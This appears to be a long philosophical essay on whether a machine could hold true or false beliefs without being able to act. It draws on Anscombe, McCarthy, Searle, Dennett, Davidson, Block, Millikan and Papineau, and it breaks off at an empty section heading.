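# Whether an artificial system can have true or false beliefs without being able to act well or badly

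## What the question means: true and false beliefs, good and bad actions

To believe something is to take it to be so, and a belief is true or false depending on how things are. To act is to do something for a purpose, and an action can go well or badly. People use their beliefs in nearly everything they do, so they rarely consider the two abilities separately. But philosophers of mind and action have asked whether something could have beliefs without being able to act. The question arises for imaginary creatures, some patients, and machines that seem only to record, compute or predict.

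In *Intention* (1957), the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe described a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists may end up identical. Suppose both include butter, but the basket contains margarine. The shopper's mistake is in what he did, and changing "butter" to "margarine" on his list would not correct it. The same change would correct the detective's mistake, which is in his record. The comparison holds whether the shopper wrote his own list, which then expresses an intention, or got it from his wife, which makes it an order.

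Philosophers now call this a difference in direction of fit. A belief, like the detective's list, should change to match the world, whereas with a desire or an intention, as with the shopper's list, the world should change. The question about belief and action is then whether there could be a detective who could not be a shopper.

The detective in the story is a poor example of something that can believe but not act, because he walks, writes, takes a fee, and could buy butter on his own way home. The philosopher Kim Frost points out in *Mental Capacities and Their Imperfect Exercises* (2012) that recording is itself an action, so a wrong entry is usually also bungled detective work. Frost therefore separates being mistaken, which is a state, from making a mistake, which is something one does. A person can pick up a false belief through idle looking, or from her upbringing, without bungling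 anything. She can also bungle without a false belief, as in Anscombe's example of someone who says to herself that she is pressing button A and presses button B. So either kind of mistake can occur without the other on a particular occasion, but everyone in these examples can both believe and act. A detective who could not be a shopper would have to be capable of false belief but incapable, under any circumstances, of bungling an action.

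Frost argues that the directions of fit of belief and desire are not mirror images. We ought to give up a false belief, without qualification, but there is no comparable sense in which the world ought to change to suit every desire, such as a desire to commit murder out of curiosity. If the two directions were mirror images, perhaps neither would make sense alone, and direction of fit might by itself settle whether a system could have true or false beliefs without being able to act well or badly. Frost also denies that Anscombe had a theory of direction of fit. He says her shopper example compares a state (believing) with an event (what the shopper does), and that later writers turned it into a comparison between two kinds of state.

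Humberstone's 1992 account of belief, which Frost examines, implies that whatever cannot intend cannot believe. It holds that what makes a state a belief is partly a further intention about it, written Intend (¬B*p* / ¬*p*), meaning that the believer intends, given that *p* is false, not to believe that *p*. Frost objects that this explains the direction of fit of belief by means of intention, whose own direction of fit also needs explaining. An intention about one's beliefs also seems to require some idea of what a false belief is, and many developmental psychologists, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), think that children lack that idea until they are at least three. Two-year-olds would then believe nothing, which is hard to accept. Direction of fit describes what sort of failing a false belief is, which is a separate matter from what a thing must be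 like in order to have one.

### Belief, representation and agency

In philosophy, "belief" implies neither doubt nor creed, as it can in ordinary speech, and the believer need not be thinking about the matter. Someone who left a mug on the desk believes that it is there while she eats lunch elsewhere, and even while she sleeps. The content of her belief is what she believes about the world, and so what would make the belief true, namely that the mug is on the desk. A hope or a fear could have the same content. Hunter, in *The Nature of Believing*, objects that only what a person believes can be true or false, and not her believing it, much as her owning *War and Peace* does not become exciting because the novel is. He may well be right about the grammar, but little is lost by calling a belief true when its content is true.

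A representation is anything that has content and can therefore be wrong. A map misrepresents a valley if it shows a bridge that a flood has carried away. A narrow ring in a tree trunk usually goes with a dry year, but if disease rather than drought made the ring narrow, the botanist who infers a drought is wrong and the ring is not. Much of the difficulty over machines is in deciding whether their inner states can be wrong, as a map can, or can only lead an observer to a wrong conclusion, as a tree ring can.

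A map represents things, but it does not clearly do so in the way a belief does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* defines intentionality as the power of minds and mental states to be about things, which has no special connection with intending. Ava's belief that the French politician Lionel Jospin is a socialist is about Jospin, though she may never have seen him. The sentences of a book are also about things, but the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality as the mark of the mental* reports that many philosophers would reply that this is only because writers and readers interpret them. On this view, the sentences have derived intentionality, while the writer's own thoughts have original intentionality. A till receipt that lists butter when the customer bought margarine is wrong in the derived way. It is a wrong record for the shop and its customers,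 but nobody would say the till therefore has a false belief. An artificial system that could not act would need something more than the till has in order to have beliefs.

An agent is something that does things for ends of its own, so what it does can go well or badly by its own standards. A cat that runs to its bowl because it is hungry is an agent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, most philosophers of action connect agency with doing things intentionally and for reasons. On the standard theory, an event is an action if the agent's beliefs, desires and intentions cause it in the right way. This makes action depend on belief, but one could accept the theory and still hold that something could have beliefs without ever acting.

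Some writers think agency requires much less than this. Barandiaran and colleagues (2009), discussed in the same encyclopedia entry, credit bacteria with a minimal agency that involves no representation of goals. Hunter counts plants as agents because they send their roots deeper in a drought, though he denies that they believe anything. If these writers are right, there are agents without beliefs, but that doesn't settle whether something can have beliefs without being an agent.

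### Where action enters theories of belief

Theories of what belief is fall into several families, and four of them differ in a useful way over the place of action.

On representational accounts, to believe that garden snails are hermaphrodites is to have a representation in one's head with that content and the right role in one's thinking, including being available for inference and for working out how to get what one wants. Fred Dretske, a leading proponent of this kind of account, holds that a believer's representations must also be ready to guide behaviour. Action usually serves in these accounts as a test of which representations count as beliefs, but philosophers who derive a state's content from what the state is for hold that its use also helps determine its content.

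Traditional dispositional accounts define belief almost entirely in terms of action. On these accounts, to believe that it is raining is to tend to act as though it were, for example by taking an umbrella, agreeing when somebody remarks on the rain, or looking surprised at a blue sky.

Functionalists define each kind of mental state by its causes and effects, including its effects on other mental states. Seeing a red shirt in good light typically causes the belief that the shirt is red, and believing that an umbrella will keep one dry, together with wanting to stay dry, typically causes an intention to take it. A belief's connection to action is one of several, along with its connections to perception and inference, and functionalists have to decide how many of these a state can lack and still be a belief.

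Interpretationists, of whom Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson are the best known, hold that having a belief consists in being best interpreted as having it, given everything one does or would do. Dennett calls predicting behaviour through such interpretation the intentional stance. If a neighbour boards up her windows and stocks up on provisions, her behaviour makes sense if she believes that a hurricane may be coming, and on this view there is no deeper fact about whether she believes it. An interpreter would have nothing to interpret in something that did nothing and would do nothing in any circumstances.

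The accounts of belief that rely most on behaviour face familiar counterexamples, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives three. A person who has just become paralysed still believes that it is raining. A Muscovite in 1937 may believe that Stalin's purges are wrong and take care never to show it. An American who never leaves home may believe that there is at least one church in Nice, and the belief may make no difference to anything he does. Many dispositionalists now respond by also counting tendencies that need not show in behaviour, such as the tendency to draw a conclusion, feel surprise or say something to oneself. Smithies goes furthest and defines belief without reference to behaviour, as feeling conviction or being disposed to feel it.

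The wider list accounts well enough for the Muscovite, but its implications for machines are less clear. If inner reactions are enough for belief, a system that cannot move might have beliefs by virtue of its inferences alone. But if felt conviction is required, a system without feelings would have no beliefs, however well it reasoned and whether or not it could act.

### What "able to act well or badly" could mean

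A being might lack agency in several different respects, and an argument that belief needs one part of agency may leave the others untouched.

The simplest part of agency is the ability to move things. This is not enough for agency, since a roof tile that falls on a car also moves things, and a paralysed person may lose this ability yet keep much of an agent's mental life. Preferences are a separate part. A being has preferences if some outcomes matter more to it than others and it would choose accordingly if it could. A paralysed patient may prefer tea to coffee and be unable to reach for either.

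A will is a capacity to settle what to do, and so to do a thing or hold back from it. On Harry Frankfurt's view, a person also has desires about her own desires, as when a smoker wants to be rid of the wish to smoke. Believing may itself involve a kind of agency. Pamela Hieronymi, in work that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, argues that we exercise agency whenever we settle a question, whether about what is so or about what to do. She distinguishes this control over our own attitudes from the voluntary control we have over our limbs. If she is right, a being that made up its mind about the weather and did nothing else would already be an agent of a sort. Belief would then require agency in this sense, but not the ability to move one's body at will.

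Someone is answerable for an error if the mistake is their own and others can ask them to account for it. Anscombe defined intentional actions as those to which a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies. If asked why he bought butter, the shopper gives a reason for buying it, whereas the detective, if asked why he wrote "butter" and if he takes the question to be about his belief, gives evidence by saying that he saw the packet. Believers seem to be as answerable as agents, though for different things. So even if belief requires answerability, it doesn't yet follow that a believer must be able to do anything except answer.

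Another possible requirement for acting well or badly is having goals of one's own. A lift that stops at the wrong floor fails its passenger, but the lift itself had no goal. Barandiaran and colleagues hold that even a bacterium has goals of its own, because it works to keep itself in existence, and they count something as a minimal agent only if it maintains itself through metabolism. By that standard, a machine that steers itself across a continent but has no metabolism is not an agent. Anyone who finds this too strict needs another way to tell when a machine's goals are its own and not those of its makers or users.

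Acting badly in this sense has little to do with morality. The man who comes home with margarine has acted badly but has done nobody a serious wrong. Hunter points out that many things can be good or bad of their kind, including chairs, roses, football coaches and backhand shots in tennis. That is a useful corrective, but it is too broad for the present purpose, since a wobbly chair is a bad chair and has not done anything. Acting badly requires an agent who either fails to reach an end or pursues one not worth reaching. Anscombe compared the way wanting relates to the good with the way judging relates to the true, and she insisted that the good takes many forms. One of her examples is a Nazi who thinks it fitting to spend his last hour killing Jews. His reasoning starts from something he sees as desirable, and it may contain no fallacy, even though the end is monstrous. He is fully an agent,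 which is one reason we can condemn him.

These parts of agency nearly always occur together in humans, but builders can add them to machines one at a time. Language models are the most familiar example. A language model is a neural network, which consists of a very large number of simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength. Its developers first train it on text. Given a passage, the network assigns a probability to each possible next piece (a word or part of a word), and the training procedure adjusts the connections to raise the probability of the piece that actually came next. While the network processes an input, its units take on temporary values called activations. To produce text, a program picks one of the likely pieces, adds it to the passage and runs the network again. Developers usually train the network further to converse or carry out tasks. They often also connect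 it to tools, so that a surrounding program carries out the searches, calculations or purchases that the network's output specifies. With all these additions, a system that could only continue a text after its first training can do things such as fill a shopping basket.

### Three answers

There are three positions one might take on whether a detective must be able to shop.

1. Belief needs an agent now. Only something that can at present act in the light of what it believes has beliefs.
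2. Belief needs a history or a kind to which agency belongs. Something that cannot act may still have beliefs if it acted once, or if it is of a sort whose members act, or if its states descend from states that guided action.
3. Belief needs no agency at all, whether present, past or ancestral.

Hunter comes close to requiring that a believer currently be an agent. On his account, to believe is to be in a position to do, think and feel things in light of a possibility, and the believer is right if that possibility obtains. He compares this to being in London. Arriving there gives a traveller no new power to walk, only the chance to walk on Regent Street. Similarly, a new belief gives a rational being reasons to use capacities she already has. Only rational beings, who can act in light of how things are or might have been, can be in this position. But his account includes thinking and feeling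 as well as doing, and a paralysed woman could still draw conclusions and feel dread because of what she believes. It is therefore open to argument how much bodily action Hunter's view requires.

A defender of the demand for present agency may also reply that the paralysed woman would fetch her umbrella if she recovered. This is true, but unless such conditionals are limited somehow, a filing cabinet would also count as a present agent, since it would fetch an umbrella if someone fitted it with legs, cameras and a computer. The natural answer is that recovery would restore the woman's own abilities, whereas the additions would turn the cabinet into a different sort of thing. But this answer appeals to what she was or to the kind of being she is, and so adopts the more lenient position, on which having the right history or being the right kind of thing is enough.

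The lenient position draws support from the argument, made by Ruth Millikan and others, that what a state is for depends on evolution or learning. On this view, two states with the same causes and effects could have different functions because they have different histories. The drawback is that two systems alike in every present respect might differ in whether they believe anything. For an artificial system, it is also not obvious which history should count, since its training, its designers' purposes and the human writing it learned from are all candidates.

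Smithies's account supports the view that belief needs no agency, provided that a being could feel conviction without any capacity to act. Others who hold this view may argue instead that perception and inference are enough for belief, so a system needs only to take in how things are, combine what it has taken in, and correct itself when new evidence arrives. Either way, they have to explain why a state of such a system can be false, as a belief can, when a tree ring narrowed by disease is not false. The usual explanation appeals to how the state is used in action, but they can't rely on it because they hold that belief doesn't require the ability to act.

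## A thermostat and a thermometer: belief as what predicts behaviour

A simple thermostat and a dial thermometer can both be built around a strip of two metals that expand at different rates, so the strip bends as the room warms. In the thermometer the strip turns a needle, and in the thermostat it works a switch that controls the boiler. Both devices register the temperature, but only the thermostat helps control it. If belief depends on action, the thermostat should be the better candidate for having beliefs, though perhaps still a poor one.

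In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, the computer scientist John McCarthy (1979) argued that we may properly say that a thermostat has beliefs. His example turns the heat on when the room is a degree below the set temperature, turns it off when the room is a degree above, and otherwise leaves it alone. He allowed it three possible beliefs (that the room is too cold, too hot, or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. He gave it no other beliefs, not even about whether the heat is on. McCarthy admitted that nobody needs this description to understand a thermostat, and that he was partly trying to provoke people who thought such talk sloppy. But he held that ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate when it gives the same information about the machine as it would about a person. It can also be convenient, because the same three beliefs describe thermostats that measure temperature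 in different ways.

McCarthy found a better example in the heating of his own house. When it became too hot upstairs, he wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed it was too cold there, or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed the water was too cold. Neither thermostat was wrong. The downstairs controller had "tried" to shut off the hot water, but a valve had stuck. A false reading and a stuck valve are different faults that need different repairs, much as the detective's mistake differs from the shopper's. A thermometer can give a false reading, but it has nothing like the stuck valve, except perhaps a jammed needle.

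The philosopher John Searle found McCarthy's claim absurd. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he asked what it would take for "that hunk of metal on the wall" to have real beliefs, which have a direction of fit and can be strong or weak, anxious or secure, rational or superstitious. He held that the study of the mind starts from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats, telephones and adding machines do not, so any theory that implies otherwise is false. He acknowledged that he was asserting this starting point without arguing for it. He thought we talk as if tools had beliefs because we make them for our own purposes and extend our own intentionality to them.

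In *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*, McCarthy (1980) denied that he had credited every machine with beliefs. He said that telephones, light switches and calculators have none, because ascribing beliefs to them is not the best way to express what anyone knows about them. He thought it sometimes is the best way to express what we know about a thermostat. For example, a child can understand that a candle held under the thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot, and that the furnace will then shut off. He compared the thermostat to the numbers 0 and 1, which nobody would need if we only counted empty sets and single things, but which belong in any good number system. The candle example shows that talk of a thermostat's beliefs can lead to correct predictions, which Searle never denied, but it leaves open whether the talk is literally true.

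### The intentional stance

Daniel Dennett's theory connects belief to behaviour by counting something as a believer if we can successfully predict what it will do by treating it as one. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), Dennett distinguished three ways that someone playing chess against a computer could predict its next move. A player taking the physical stance applies the laws of nature to the machine's parts and traces the currents through its circuits. A player taking the design stance ignores what the machine is made of and assumes it will work as designed, so the player could find the move by following the program's instructions by hand. Most people predict an alarm clock this way, without knowing whether it has a spring or a battery. Dennett thought that by 1971 the best chess programs had become too complicated for even their designers to predict from the design stance. A player could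 still take the intentional stance, which means working out the best move and expecting the computer to make it.

In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) presented this strategy as a procedure. Suppose a player leaves a knight where the program's rook could take it, but has a bishop ready to recapture.

1. Treat the system as a rational agent. The player assumes that the program will choose sensibly.
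2. Work out what beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose. The program has received every move so far, so it ought to believe that the bishop guards the knight.
3. Work out what desires it ought to have, on the same grounds. It ought to want to win, and therefore not to exchange a rook for a knight, which is usually worth less.
4. Predict that it will act to further those desires in the light of those beliefs. It will leave the knight alone.

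The intentional stance often can't predict the machine's exact move, but it narrows the options, since perhaps half a dozen of the many legal moves in a typical position have any merit. Its predictions are also riskier than those of the design stance. A breakdown can make both kinds of prediction fail, but a poorly designed machine will surprise an opponent who takes the intentional stance even when it works exactly as designed.

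For the second step, Dennett's rule is to attribute to the system all the truths that are relevant to its interests and that its experience has made available. False beliefs need a special explanation, which usually involves true ones. A man may believe something false because he correctly believes that Jones told him so and that Jones is clever. Under this rule, the beliefs we attribute to a system depend on the interests we attribute to it. The chess program must also possess its information in a way that guides its choice of moves, and merely storing it is not enough. In Dennett's earlier paper, a sheik who owns the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* but knows no English possesses its contents only in a sense too weak to explain anything he does.

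On this theory, a believer is any system for which the strategy yields many reliable predictions of behaviour. Dennett excludes a lectern, even though it behaves as it would if it believed it was at the centre of the civilised world and wanted to stay there. His reason is that we already knew it would stay put, and merely chose a belief and a desire to fit. With people, animals and chess programs, the strategy gives us predictions that we could not in practice get otherwise.

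This makes belief sound relative to the limits of the person predicting. The philosopher Robert Nozick raised this difficulty with Dennett by imagining Martians who could predict everything people do from the movements of particles. Dennett answers that Martians who predicted only in this way would miss something real. They might foresee the exact finger movements a stockbroker makes to order 500 shares of General Motors. But indefinitely many other movements, by the same broker or another, would have had the same effect on the market, and the Martians would not see what these had in common. He also imagines a contest in which a Martian and a human overhear a woman on the telephone asking her husband, who is bringing his boss home to dinner, to buy wine on the way. The human predicts that a car will arrive within the hour and that two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The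 Martian can match this only by calculating every turn and near collision on the route, and cannot see how the human did it with so little information.

In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett made the idea more exact using the mathematics of data compression. A pattern is really present in some data if the data can be described more compactly than by listing every item, whether or not anyone has found that description. A description that gets some items wrong may still be worth having if it is short enough. Taking the intentional stance is optional, but how well it would work is an objective matter.

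A thermostat satisfies Dennett's definition only marginally. Its states are hardly about heat, he points out, since the same control mechanism could be attached to other devices to regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. At most, we can say it believes that something is too high or too low. Suppose we give it an eye that can pick out shivering people, an ear so that people can tell it how cold it is, and enough geography to conclude that it is probably somewhere cold if it learns that it is in Winnipeg in December. We also let it choose the boiler's fuel, buy from the cheapest reliable dealer and check the weather stripping. More kinds of evidence can now produce each of its states, and it can use each state to reach more conclusions. It also becomes harder to think of anything else the device could be regulating, until only one interpretation is practical. At that point, according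 to Dennett, the device has beliefs about heat and about this room. He thinks the simple thermostat and a person differ greatly in degree, with no single point between them at which representation begins.

### The strategy applied to a thermometer

Suppose someone takes the intentional stance towards a thermometer in a hall at 19 degrees. The thermometer ought to believe that the hall is at 19 degrees, but nothing in its situation suggests what it ought to want. It is no better off at one temperature than at another, and without a desire the supposed belief leads to no prediction. The rule about relevant truths gives the same result, since a thermometer has no interests to which truths could be relevant. Dennett also holds that an inner feature can be a representation only through its role in regulating the behaviour of an intentional system.

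One could object that showing the temperature is itself behaviour. In a note, Dennett lists communicating, predicting and observing among the modes of action, and says he can't see why we would call something intelligent if it did none of them. McCarthy wanted to count a machine's assertions among its beliefs, unless we suppose it has a reason to lie. Perhaps, then, the thermometer believes that the hall is at 19 degrees, wants to tell people so, and moves its needle to 19.

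This prediction is correct, but we could already predict from the design stance that a working thermometer shows the temperature. As with the lectern, we chose the desire to fit what we knew would happen. A real wish to inform would produce other behaviour too. A porter who wants visitors to know the temperature will speak up if a coat covers the dial, repeat himself if someone mishears, and disregard the reading when the sun is on the instrument. The thermometer has no other way of informing us, so if its needle jams, we have no reason to say that it tried to tell us something and failed.

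The thermostat does little better by this standard, since the design stance already predicts everything it does. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, proposes a stricter test, which he calls the unity condition. An animal may seek food in many ways, in response to many sensory inputs. No single chemical explanation covers them all, but in every case we can say that the animal wants food and does what it thinks will provide it. Beliefs and desires then unify facts that would otherwise seem unrelated. In the simple thermostat, the same bending strip closes the switch every time, so one mechanical explanation already covers every case. The thermostat does have something we can treat as a goal, which lets us distinguish a false reading from a failure to achieve the goal, but this is a small advantage over the thermometer.

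McCarthy considered a case between the two, a thermostat whose wires to the furnace have been cut. It still responds to the temperature but no longer affects it. McCarthy wanted to say that it still knows whether the room is too cold, because thinking of it this way might help someone repair it. He justified this by saying that we may regard it as a broken temperature control system, not just a collection of parts. This applies the lenient position on belief and agency to a machine. His justification does not support attributing beliefs to a thermometer that never controlled anything.

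A more elaborate thermometer might have a stronger claim to having beliefs. Dennett improves both how his thermostat learns about the world and what it can do, but we could improve only how it learns. Imagine an instrument with the eye, the ear and the knowledge of geography whose only output is still a number on a display. If its heat sensor reads 30 degrees, but it can see people shivering and has learned that it is in Winnipeg in December, we might predict that it will distrust the sensor and display a low figure. We would predict this by asking what it ought to conclude, and tracing the program by hand might be hopeless. We would need to suppose only one desire, to display its best estimate. So Dennett's test rules out the ordinary thermometer partly because so little goes on inside it, and it is less clear that the test rules out a sophisticated instrument that only reports.

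### Davidson: interpretation and the idea of error

Donald Davidson, the other leading interpretationist, set a much higher standard. In *Radical Interpretation* (1973), he imagined someone trying to understand speakers of an unknown language. The interpreter may be able to tell that a speaker usually holds the sentence "Es regnet" true when it is raining nearby. But whether he holds a sentence true depends on both what it means and what he believes. If he accepts "Es regnet" under a clear sky, he may have a false belief about the weather, or the sentence may mean something else. Davidson's interpreter starts by assuming that the speaker is mostly consistent and mostly right about his surroundings, which is known as the principle of charity. David Lewis proposed similar principles.

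Davidson later brought desire into the same scheme. What a person chooses depends on how likely he thinks the various outcomes are and how much he wants them, so an interpreter can't infer either from a single choice. The interpreter has to assign beliefs, desires and meanings together, in a way that makes sense of what the person says and does. A thermometer gives an interpreter almost nothing to interpret. It makes no choices, and we already know what the figures on its dial mean because its makers printed them there.

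Davidson also argued, in *Thought and Talk* (1975), that a creature cannot have beliefs unless it understands that it might be mistaken, and so has the idea of a belief that is true or false. He thought that only those who can interpret the speech of others have that idea. *Rational Animals* (1982) supports the argument with an example about surprise. Someone believes there is a coin in his pocket, empties the pocket and finds none. To be surprised, in Davidson's sense, he must notice the contrast between what he believed and what he now sees, and so recognise that his belief was false. The same paper considers an observer who knows nothing about how a heat-seeking missile is built. The observer might be justified in saying that the missile wants to hit an aircraft and believes that turning left will help. Davidson says the observer would be wrong, because the missile moves as it does because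 of the beliefs and desires of the people who built it, and it lacks the rich behaviour of something with beliefs of its own.

This would exclude the thermostat, and also the elaborate thermometer, which can revise an estimate without any idea of what a mistake is. It would also mean that every believer is an agent, since interpreting and answering other speakers are things that agents do. But like Humberstone's account of belief, the argument seems to deny beliefs to very young children. A two-year-old who looks for her shoes under the bed surely believes that they are there. Davidson later acknowledged that we lack a good vocabulary for what lies between mindless nature and full thought. That may be true, but we already describe the two-year-old successfully by saying what she believes. Davidson seems more likely to have described a sophisticated kind of belief than to have found what all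 belief requires.

### Objections to the intentional stance

Dennett assumes that believers are rational, but people often are not. In *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, Stephen Stich (2011) gives the example of a boy at a lemonade stand who hands back the wrong change. We suppose that the boy is bad at sums, not that he thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents or wants to cheat his customer of two cents. Similarly, an astronaut may put his craft into a spin because he forgot to allow for the gravity of an asteroid he could see through the window. Such explanations are common, but Stich argues that they make no sense for an ideally rational system, which would believe everything that follows from its beliefs. He also thinks that evolution does not guarantee that we are close to this ideal. An animal that avoids everything resembling a food that once made it ill may have many false beliefs and live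 longer because of them.

Stich finds two replies in Dennett's work. The hard line is that once people depart from rationality, no description of their beliefs is quite coherent, and we fall back on the design stance. This seems plainly wrong about the boy. The soft line allows for imperfect systems, with set limits on memory and reasoning, and treats them as variations on the ideal. Dennett hesitated over this too, and compared setting a permitted level of error to adding a chess rule that allows a certain number of illegal moves. In *True Believers*, however, he says that one starts by assuming perfect rationality and revises downward as needed. He adds that when people are badly confused or self-deceived, there may be no fact about exactly what they believe.

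The softer reply handles the lemonade stand well enough, but Stich doubts that we need the ideal. On his account, we measure other people against ourselves. When we say that someone believes something, we mean that they are in a state similar to the one that would lead us to assert it sincerely. Part of that similarity is the role the state plays in inference. This explains why we can easily say what someone believes when they make a familiar mistake, but struggle when they are very unlike us. The thermostat does badly by this measure because it makes no inferences.

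Ned Block raised a different difficulty in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He imagined a machine that converses by typed messages. Its programmers have listed in advance every sensible conversation that could take place in an hour, a vast but finite number because people can type only so fast. Each time the person sends a message, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with everything typed so far and sends the next line. Its answers would be as sensible as a person's, and we could predict them just as well by asking what a rational speaker would say. Yet Block thought the machine had no more intelligence than a toaster, because its programmers had done all the thinking.

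Nobody could build this machine. Even if the person had only 100 sensible things to say at each turn, a conversation in which he spoke 40 times could go in 10<sup>80</sup> ways, which is about the estimated number of atoms in the observable universe. Dennett makes the related point that small increases in what a system can take in or do tend to multiply its internal complexity, so a compact brain that copes with so much must have some efficient way of generating its behaviour. In practice, then, anything that behaves as flexibly as a person will have more inside it than a list. But Block can reply that if the theory says believing just is being predictable in this way, an imaginary machine is enough to refute it.

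People's reactions to such cases also depend on how the story is told. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an alien called Rudolfo who arrives by spacecraft and becomes a tax lawyer and football fan. Most of us would readily say that he believes a field goal is worth three points, without knowing what is in his head. Perhaps we assume that something in there works out his responses, and would change our minds if we found Block's list.

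Stich uses a similar case to argue that a useful description need not state a fact. Dennett has called beliefs idealised fictions in a system for predicting action, and he concedes that we would no longer count some people as believers if we discovered they were organic puppets controlled by Martians. But their behaviour would be just as predictable. Stich concludes that the beliefs we care about, at least when we hold people responsible, are more than aids to prediction. Searle objects more broadly that having a mind must be a feature of the thing itself. Otherwise, he says, an observer could treat people as mindless and hurricanes as having minds.

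In 1971 Dennett said only that we can predict some systems by ascribing beliefs to them, and that it made no difference to the prediction whether we called these beliefs or something else. By 1981 he held that having a belief is just being predictable in this way, and that the success of the predictions is an objective fact. The later view answers Searle's point about hurricanes, because treating a hurricane as a rational agent would not help anyone forecast it. It doesn't answer the point about the puppets. Dennett might say that the pattern in their behaviour really belongs to the Martians, but then whether something has beliefs depends on where its behaviour comes from as well as how predictable it is.

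Block's machine and the puppets suggest that a system needs the right inner workings to have beliefs, however it behaves. They do not show that these would be enough without any behaviour. Stich himself treats beliefs as inner states that help to cause what people do, so a system that only reasoned would resemble us in its inferences but not in acting on them.

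## A frog and a fly: content fixed by what a signal is used for

If beliefs are inner states, something must make each of them about one thing and not another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) uses a simple case to show that beliefs could never be false if each were about whatever causes it, a view it calls the crude causal theory. Joan sees a small fox and wrongly believes that there is a cat. On the crude theory, the fox helps to determine what her belief is about, so the belief means that there is a cat or a small fox, which is true. Anything else that fooled her would add another alternative to the belief's meaning, so she could never make a mistake. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem.

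Philosophers often discuss this problem using frogs, because a frog will stick out its tongue at almost any small, dark thing that passes at the right speed and distance. Usually the thing is an insect, but Allen's *A Tale of Two Froggies* describes experiments in which frogs snapped at lead pellets just as readily. Before the tongue moves, a signal passes from the frog's eye to its brain. We would like to say that the signal is false when a pellet sets it off. But on the crude theory that a signal means whatever sets it off, this one means "insect or pellet" and is true in both cases.

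If that were right, the signal could not be false, just as a tree ring cannot. Several of the best-developed explanations of how a state can be false rely on action.

### Producers, consumers and functions

The American philosopher Ruth Millikan explains error in terms of biological functions, an approach called teleosemantics. In her sense, a thing's function is what earlier things of its kind did that explains why the kind still exists. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because pumping blood kept animals alive long enough to reproduce. Hearts also make noise, but that is not their function, because the noise didn't help animals survive or reproduce. A heart too diseased to pump still has the function of pumping, but fails to perform it. In *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, Millikan (1995) traces the possibility of misrepresentation to failures of this general sort.

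On Millikan's theory, a producer makes a representation and a consumer responds to it, and selection has fitted the two to work together. In the frog, the producer is the visual system and the consumer is the mechanism that shoots out the tongue. The consumer's function is to get food, since that is how it helped ancestral frogs leave offspring. To find out what the signal means, Millikan considers the occasions when the consumer got food and asks what the signal had to correspond to for the consumer to succeed in the usual way. Shooting out the tongue fed the frog when there was food in front of it, so the signal means that there is frog food here now, and it is false when a pellet sets it off.

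A signal can have content even if it is rarely true. Millikan points out that the eyeblink reflex may go off uselessly many times for each time it keeps something out of the eye, and that keeping things out is still its function. A signal can also have content if it has never occurred before. The direction and length of a honeybee's dance show other bees the direction and distance of the flight to nectar. A particular dance may be new in the history of bees, but it has a meaning because selection favoured the whole system that matches dances to places.

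David Papineau, who developed a similar theory in the 1980s, states the reasoning in general form. In *Teleosemantics* (2016), he illustrates it with the vervet monkeys of Kenya, which run into the trees when they hear the alarm call for leopards, look up at the call for eagles and look down at the call for snakes. The meaning of the leopard call follows in four steps.

1. The call, R, prompts some behaviour, B, in the monkeys that hear it. They run into the trees.
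2. Their response has a biological end, E, which in this case is survival.
3. Some condition, C, ensures that B will bring about E. Running into the trees keeps a monkey alive if there is a leopard about.
4. R represents C. The call means that there is a leopard about, and it is true if there is one.

None of these steps refers to what makes monkeys give the call. Papineau supposes, for the sake of argument, that passing clouds or aeroplanes set off most eagle calls. The call would still mean "eagle", because a monkey gains nothing by looking up at a cloud. Frequent false alarms would make biological sense, since a wasted glance does far less harm than a missed eagle.

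Papineau thinks the account also escapes a regress. Suppose a sentence has its meaning because people interpret it, and interpreting it means having a thought with the same meaning. We then have to explain the meaning of the thought. On this account, though, a monkey interprets the leopard call simply by running up a tree, so the regress stops at something the animal does. The same explanation works equally well when the producer and consumer of a signal are parts of one animal, so it could explain original intentionality.

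### Useful falsehoods and uncertain translations

Critics object that selection favours useful states whether or not they are true. A thirsty monkey may set off for a stream, falsely believing it has water, and come across a pool on the way. Papineau replies that the belief has not done its job, which was to match the monkey's behaviour to water in the stream. Similarly, an insect's camouflage hasn't done its job if it saves the insect by delighting a child whose laughter frightens off a bird.

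A harder case is people who overrate their social standing and are more enterprising for it. If they have the belief because it makes them more enterprising, it is useful because it is false. Papineau answers that such a belief has two functions, as large earlobes may help with both hearing and regulating body temperature. It keeps up a person's spirits and guides her in getting what she wants. If she enters a popularity contest to win $100, the belief will help her win only if she really is popular. This is a fair reply, but it assumes that guiding action is the function that fixes content, which a believer in pure recorders would dispute.

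Functions also leave some doubt about exactly what a signal means. Catching an insect does the frog no good unless it swallows and digests the insect, and may do it harm if the insect is infected or a crow is standing nearby. So the signal might mean that there is an insect, or something to fill the stomach, or uninfected food with no crow in sight. Papineau answers that the tongue mechanism has done its own job once it catches the insect, just as a heart has done its job if it pumps blood that the lungs have failed to supply with oxygen. He concludes that the signal means there is a flying insect in a certain direction. On the crow, Millikan says that the frog's eye could have the function of producing such a detailed signal only if it were sensitive to those details, and it isn't.

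Allen doubts that the frog example can settle such disputes, because no scientific work depends on how we translate frogs' signals. He suggests looking at how scientists treat animal calls. Vervets tend to give the alarm only when other monkeys who could benefit are nearby, and without a hearer the call would do no good. Yet biologists translate the call as "predator", not as "predator and companion". They evidently don't derive its meaning directly from the conditions that make it useful. Millikan could reply that the monkeys who respond to a call need it to match the presence of a predator, not their own presence.

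### Signals that describe and direct at once

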